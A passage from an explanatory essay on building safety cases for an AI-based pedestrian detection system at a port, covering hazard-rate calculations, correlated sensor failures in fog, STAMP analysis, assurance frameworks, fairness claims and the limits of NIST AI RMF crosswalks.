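NIST expects a company to know enough after Map to decide initially whether to go ahead. Under Manage 2.1, it should also consider alternatives that do not use AI. The port could, for example, keep people out of the lanes. Adler and Klaes explain that machinery engineers, like makers of medical devices, should try a safer design before adding protective devices or warnings. A footbridge that halved the number of people crossing the lanes would halve the number of failures to stop, however badly the camera and laser performed.

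### The calculation in the safety case

Suppose a person is in a vehicle's path 0.02 times an hour, or once every 50 hours. The camera misses 1 person in 1,000, and the laser fails 1 time in 100. The vehicle fails to stop only if both devices fail, so the hazard rate is:

0.02 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.0000002 per hour

That is 2 failures per 10 million hours, a fifth of the tolerable rate. The fleet can be expected to fail to stop for someone about once in 50 years.

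The port needs both the camera and the laser. With only the camera, the rate would be 20 times the tolerance, and with only the laser it would be 200 times. The camera would miss someone about once in 50,000 hours, and IEC 61508 allows a claim this modest for ordinary control equipment that is independent of the safety function. The laser then has the same role as the turbine's trip, and must fail in no more than 1 in 20 of the cases that the camera misses.

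By the 3/*n* bound, the port needs about 3,000 representative encounters without a miss to support the camera's figure, and about 300 without a failure to support the laser's. If it staged an encounter every five minutes, the camera trials would take 250 hours. The AI RMF allows this kind of evidence, since its text on Measure calls for performance assessments "with associated measures of uncertainty".

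However, a camera that misses 1 person in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. To have an 80% chance of passing, it could miss no more than about 1 person in 13,000. The port should find out roughly how good the camera is before it books the trial, or plan a longer trial that allows for a few misses.

The encounters are also difficult to make independent and representative. If the same ten volunteers walk past in clean yellow vests on a dry afternoon, 3,000 encounters may provide little more information than a few dozen. The port needs to test the vehicle around people who kneel to free a jammed lashing rod, carry things that hide their outline, and work in the rain at night.

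### How fog uses up the tolerance

The calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is correct only if the laser is no more likely to fail when the camera does. Fog could easily make both fail together, because it scatters the laser's light and hides people from the camera.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Laser fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2% | 1 in 40 | 9 in 100 |
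| No fog | 98% | 1 in 2,000 | 8 in 1,000 |
| Average | 100% | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

The averages haven't changed, so the test reports on the camera and the laser would still be correct. But half of the camera's misses now happen in fog, where the laser is much less reliable. Overall, the laser fails in about 5% of the cases the camera misses. The hazard rate becomes 0.02 × 1/1,000 × 5/100, or 1 in a million hours, which uses up the whole tolerance.

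An engineer who writes the multiplication into a safety case has to say why it is valid. The honest answer is "because the two devices fail independently", and an assessor can then ask for evidence. A risk register, the list of risks and controls that many companies keep, can hide the same assumption:

| Risk | Likelihood | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a person | 1 in 1,000 | Laser | Low |
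| Laser fails to stop the vehicle | 1 in 100 | Camera | Low |

Each row looks reasonable and relies on the other, but neither covers both devices failing for the same reason. A careful team could add a row for fog, and a carelessly written safety case could omit the assumption that the devices fail independently. But the safety case has a step where that assumption belongs, so an omission is easier to notice.

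Kroll and colleagues warn that companies often multiply the failure rates of separate components and then ignore the result because it is small. They say this gives a false sense of control, particularly when a company accepts the manufacturer's figures and leaves maintenance out of the calculation. At the port, salt spray could cloud the camera lens and the laser's window on the same day if nobody cleaned them.

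Assuming independence also greatly reduces the testing needed. The tolerance allows both devices to fail together in 1 encounter in 20,000. To show this directly, the port would need 60,000 encounters without a joint failure, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each. The two separate trials require 3,300 encounters.

A faster method is to create conditions in which the camera misses people, perhaps with a fog machine, and test the laser there. If the laser worked in 60 such cases in a row, the port could be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 5% of such cases. A laser that fails 9% of the time in fog would almost certainly not pass, and the port would find the problem within a few days.

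The port could then stop the vehicles in fog, which would reduce their working time by perhaps 2%. The hazard rate would drop to about 8 in 100 million hours. Even if the visibility sensor failed to detect one foggy hour in ten, the rate would stay below 2 in 10 million hours. This assumes that the visibility sensor's failures are unrelated to those of the camera and laser, which the port would also have to justify.

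Replacing the laser with a second neural network could make the problem worse. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between larger, more accurate models from different companies. Networks that process camera images may behave differently from language models, but the port should not assume that two networks fail independently just because different suppliers trained them.

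### A hazard that sensor tests would miss

Suppose that after the laser stops a vehicle, an operator in the control room has to release it, and looks at the camera picture first. If the network missed a mechanic because she was in deep shadow, the operator may not see her either, and may assume that the laser reacted to a piece of rubbish. If operators wrongly release the vehicle in 5% of these cases, and it then moves off with the laser overridden, they add about 1 dangerous event per million hours, which equals the entire tolerance even though the laser worked perfectly.

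No test of the camera or the laser would reveal this. Kroll and colleagues argue that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, because accidents can come from the way people and machines interact. They recommend trying STAMP on AI systems. In this method, developed by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, engineers diagram who or what can control each part of a system and what information comes back to them, then search the diagram for routes to a dangerous state.

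A STAMP diagram of the port would show that the operator can override the laser using information from the camera that has just failed. The port could fix this by preventing any release until the laser's field is clear or someone has walked over to look. Kroll and colleagues are not sure how well STAMP will work for systems that learn from examples, and they warn that a company could mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. But STAMP is a sensible addition to the port's hazard analysis because it doesn't require failure rates.

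### Releasing and monitoring the vehicle

The port should write down its release conditions before the trials, so that nobody can relax them to fit the results. Tan describes a computer analysis of part of an aircraft wing in which some of the calculated stresses were comfortably low, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough fell short of a standard set in advance. Those results did not count as a pass, and an engineer had to judge them separately. Similarly, if only 40 of the port's 3,000 encounters were in heavy rain, a perfect score should not be enough to release the vehicle for work in heavy rain.

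The managers also need to commit to stopping the fleet. Kroll and colleagues describe how large internet companies handle a similar conflict with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure beyond which engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually override it, but they have to explain why. The port could set a similar limit on the number of people the camera misses, after which the vehicles stop until an engineer has found the cause.

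Robotaxi companies have trouble counting the people that their vehicles never detected. The port can count its misses by recording each time the laser stops a vehicle for a person the camera did not detect. The fleet should encounter about 2,000 people a year and miss two. With a limit of six misses a year, the port would stop the fleet unnecessarily about once in 60 years. But it would detect a fourfold increase in the miss rate within a year only about 80% of the time, and a doubling only about 20% of the time.

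More seriously, this indicator cannot count cases in which the laser also fails. The only witness to such a failure may be a mechanic who had to jump out of the way. Measure 3.3 of the AI RMF calls for a process through which users and affected communities can report problems, and here those reports provide safety evidence that no sensor on the vehicle can provide.

### The April 2025 framework

Kapusta and colleagues published the closest thing to a general method for this in April 2025. Their defence framework takes its definition of an AI system from the AI RMF and draws on ISO 14971, IEC 61508 and the general risk management standard ISO 31000. Everything in it supports the claim that, if people use the system as planned, it will do its job and create no unacceptable risks, from development to retirement.

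The port would work through three phases:

1. Prepare. It describes the vehicle, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and decides what evidence each needs and who will accept it.
2. Establish. It tests the vehicle, fixes the problems, checks that the fixes worked, and repeats this until the people it named accept the argument.
3. Maintain. It monitors the vehicles, controls changes such as retraining, and reassesses them at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk appears.

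The claim covers usefulness as well as risk, so a vehicle that stopped for every seagull would not meet it. The second phase also links Measure 2.6 to Manage 1.1, which the AI RMF does not do, because a system does not count as assured until the relevant people have accepted its main argument.

The framework also helps by bringing separate reviews together. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a security team might look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither considers whether an attacker could fool the robot's AI with a specially designed pattern. At the port, someone could print such a pattern on a jacket. Separate reviews also waste time because developers have to repeat tests or write slightly different reports for each office.

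The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk or specify who should do the work or accept the result. The port could name two of its own managers, set a tolerance ten times as high, and still follow every step. Kapusta and colleagues expect developers to get these requirements from their own organisation, which is reasonable in a military with established safety rules but less so in a company with none.

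Adler and Klaes suggest how to divide the argument when several companies are involved. The camera's supplier makes a claim about the camera, the manufacturer makes one about the vehicle in its intended use, and the port makes one about the vehicle in its own yard. Each claim comes with assumptions that someone else has to satisfy. If the supplier guarantees its 1 in 1,000 figure only when visibility is above 100 metres, the port can tell before it starts work that the guarantee doesn't cover fog.

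For the hazard analysis, Schnitzer and colleagues offer a list of AI hazards and a process that runs alongside development. They consider general guidance such as the AI RMF too abstract to put into practice easily. The first hazard on their list is an inadequate specification of the operating conditions, such as a port's specification that omits fog. Some of their other hazards, such as a poor choice of model, are hard to measure, so they suggest requiring the developer to justify the choice in writing.

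### Fairness, privacy and security claims

The AI RMF covers much more than safety, and researchers have tried to broaden the safety case in the same way. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template for arguing that a particular use of AI is ethically acceptable, meaning that "none of the affected stakeholders could reasonably object" to it. The argument has four main branches, taken from medical ethics: the system benefits people, does them no unjustified harm, respects their autonomy, and distributes the benefits and risks fairly. The harm branch includes safety, security and privacy. Transparency supports all four branches.

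The branch on fair distribution would require the port's safety case to consider how risk is spread among workers. Suppose a tenth of the workers have dark skin, and the camera misses 1 in 200 of them but only 1 in 1,800 of the others. The average is still 1 in 1,000 and the hazard rate has not changed, so the vehicle stays within its tolerance. But the workers with dark skin face nine times the risk of their colleagues. To support a claim that the camera misses no more than 1 in 1,000 in either group, the port would need 3,000 encounters with each group without a miss.

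Even then, equal miss rates would not show that the system is fair, because the port could achieve them by making the camera worse for everyone else. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fair by design* that developers can easily game such statistics and that measures of fairness can conflict. Their example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. COMPAS's developer had to favour one measure over the other but never published its reasons.

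Kaas and colleagues want developers to explain that kind of choice in an assurance case, and to consider fairness from the start of a project instead of only just before release. They apply this to software that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They also point out that most work on fairness considers only the people a system makes predictions about. At the port, the control-room operators might also have a fairness complaint if managers blamed them for releasing a vehicle when the camera had shown them nothing.

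Privacy and security claims are more straightforward. The port might claim that it uses camera footage only to investigate stops and deletes it after 30 days, and support this with access records. It might also claim that nobody outside the control room can release a stopped vehicle, and support this by paying experts to try to release one from outside. Under the AI RMF alone, the port could document that it keeps footage forever. If it instead claims to delete footage after 30 days, its records can show whether that claim is false.

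Developers can already build such arguments with the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a free tool from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York. Researchers have tried the approach in the Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* and, for healthcare voice agents, in *Ethics in conversation* (2023). *E-LENS* (2025) recommends making the ethical argument about an AI model part of the safety argument for the whole system. This suits the port's camera, because if it often misses a worker, that is both a safety problem and a fairness problem.

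The main doubt is whether "reasonably object" can work as a test. A safety engineer can show that a hazard rate is above one in a million, but a manager and a dock worker may never agree on whose objection is reasonable. Porter and colleagues intend the template to support human judgement, not replace it, and want the people affected to help write and check each case. Their involvement makes the argument more credible only if they can change the result.

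### What crosswalks leave out

Many organisations try to combine frameworks with a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one to items in another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen for the AI RMF. NIST says that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other.

The crosswalk with ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management systems, shows why this warning is necessary. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk, which is on NIST's site, and it matches Measure 2.6 with clauses on event logs, monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. These activities are all relevant to safety, but the port could do them well and learn that its vehicles were dangerous, whereas Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that they are safe.

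The match for Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, is even weaker. It corresponds to a single clause, 6.1.1, which the crosswalk labels "Objective" in that row and "General" in others. Measure 1.3, on independent assessment, corresponds partly to an internal audit programme. NIST (2025) also posted a crosswalk with ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. That crosswalk matches the whole of Govern with a list of clauses that have titles such as "Leadership and commitment". This shows that both documents discuss leadership, but doesn't explain what leaders should do under either one.

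None of the listed crosswalks covers a safety standard for machinery, vehicles, aircraft or medical devices. One reason may be that NIST requires a crosswalk to map the AI RMF to a resource that is free online, and most safety standards cost money. But NIST apparently applies this rule loosely, since it lists a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which is not free either.

Dhiman identifies three differences between frameworks that no crosswalk can remove: their legal status, what they govern and how they define risk. He recommends that companies share evidence between frameworks but keep the verdicts separate. The port could truthfully report that it follows the AI RMF, that it has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and that its vehicles exceed their tolerance in fog. Averaging these results into a single score would hide the problem in fog, which could get someone killed.

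The port's table of documents has the same weakness as any crosswalk. It matches Map 1.5 with a limit of one failure per million hours, but a company that wrote "our tolerance for injuries is low" would also satisfy Map 1.5. A more useful crosswalk would have a column for rigour that states how strong the evidence must be, who must accept it, and what happens if they refuse.

Companies also need to check that their controls work. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risk. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. The port could run a simple check by moving a dummy in front of a few vehicles every month.

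### Harms that are not hazards

Some harms do not fit into a safety case. The port's vehicles do the work of about 60 drivers, who may lose their jobs. No dangerous state precedes this harm, which would happen because the vehicles work as intended. Constant filming might also make people feel watched, even if the port never misuses the footage.

Kroll and colleagues ask whether describing social harms in the language of safety engineering would narrow people's understanding of them. The worry is reasonable because engineers tend to replace harms that are hard to measure with ones that are easier to measure. Their example is a healthcare program that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. American health services spend less on black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated black patients' needs, even though its developers had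 been concerned about bias. A fairness claim based on those costs could have looked well supported.

The AI RMF handles harms such as job losses better than a safety case does. The port examines non-monetary costs under Map 3.2, and it consults the people affected under Map 5.2. It could then negotiate retraining and redundancy pay with the drivers' union. A formal argument that the job losses were acceptable would probably persuade nobody. It would also lengthen the safety case, which the mechanics who know about salt on the lenses need to be able to read.

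### The cost for low-risk systems

The port probably also uses AI for other things, such as predicting when ships will arrive. A wrong prediction makes some lorries wait, so hiring an outside assessor and running thousands of trials for that system would waste money. Wasil and colleagues likewise limit affirmative safety to advanced, high-risk AI.

The AI RMF already provides a way to separate the two kinds of system. A company keeps an inventory of its AI systems under Govern 1.6 and decides how much risk management each one needs under Govern 1.3. The port could also record in the inventory whether a wrong output from each system could contribute to an injury. Any system for which this is possible needs a safety case or a place in an existing one, while a page of notes is enough for the rest.

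The port has to answer this question carefully, because a system can affect safety without controlling a machine. Suppose the port starts using the arrival predictions to schedule maintenance, and the new schedule sends crews into the lanes while the vehicles are running. If people are then in a vehicle's path 0.1 times an hour instead of 0.02, the hazard rate rises fivefold to one in a million hours. The new schedule would use up the whole tolerance, as the fog did, without any change to the camera or the laser.
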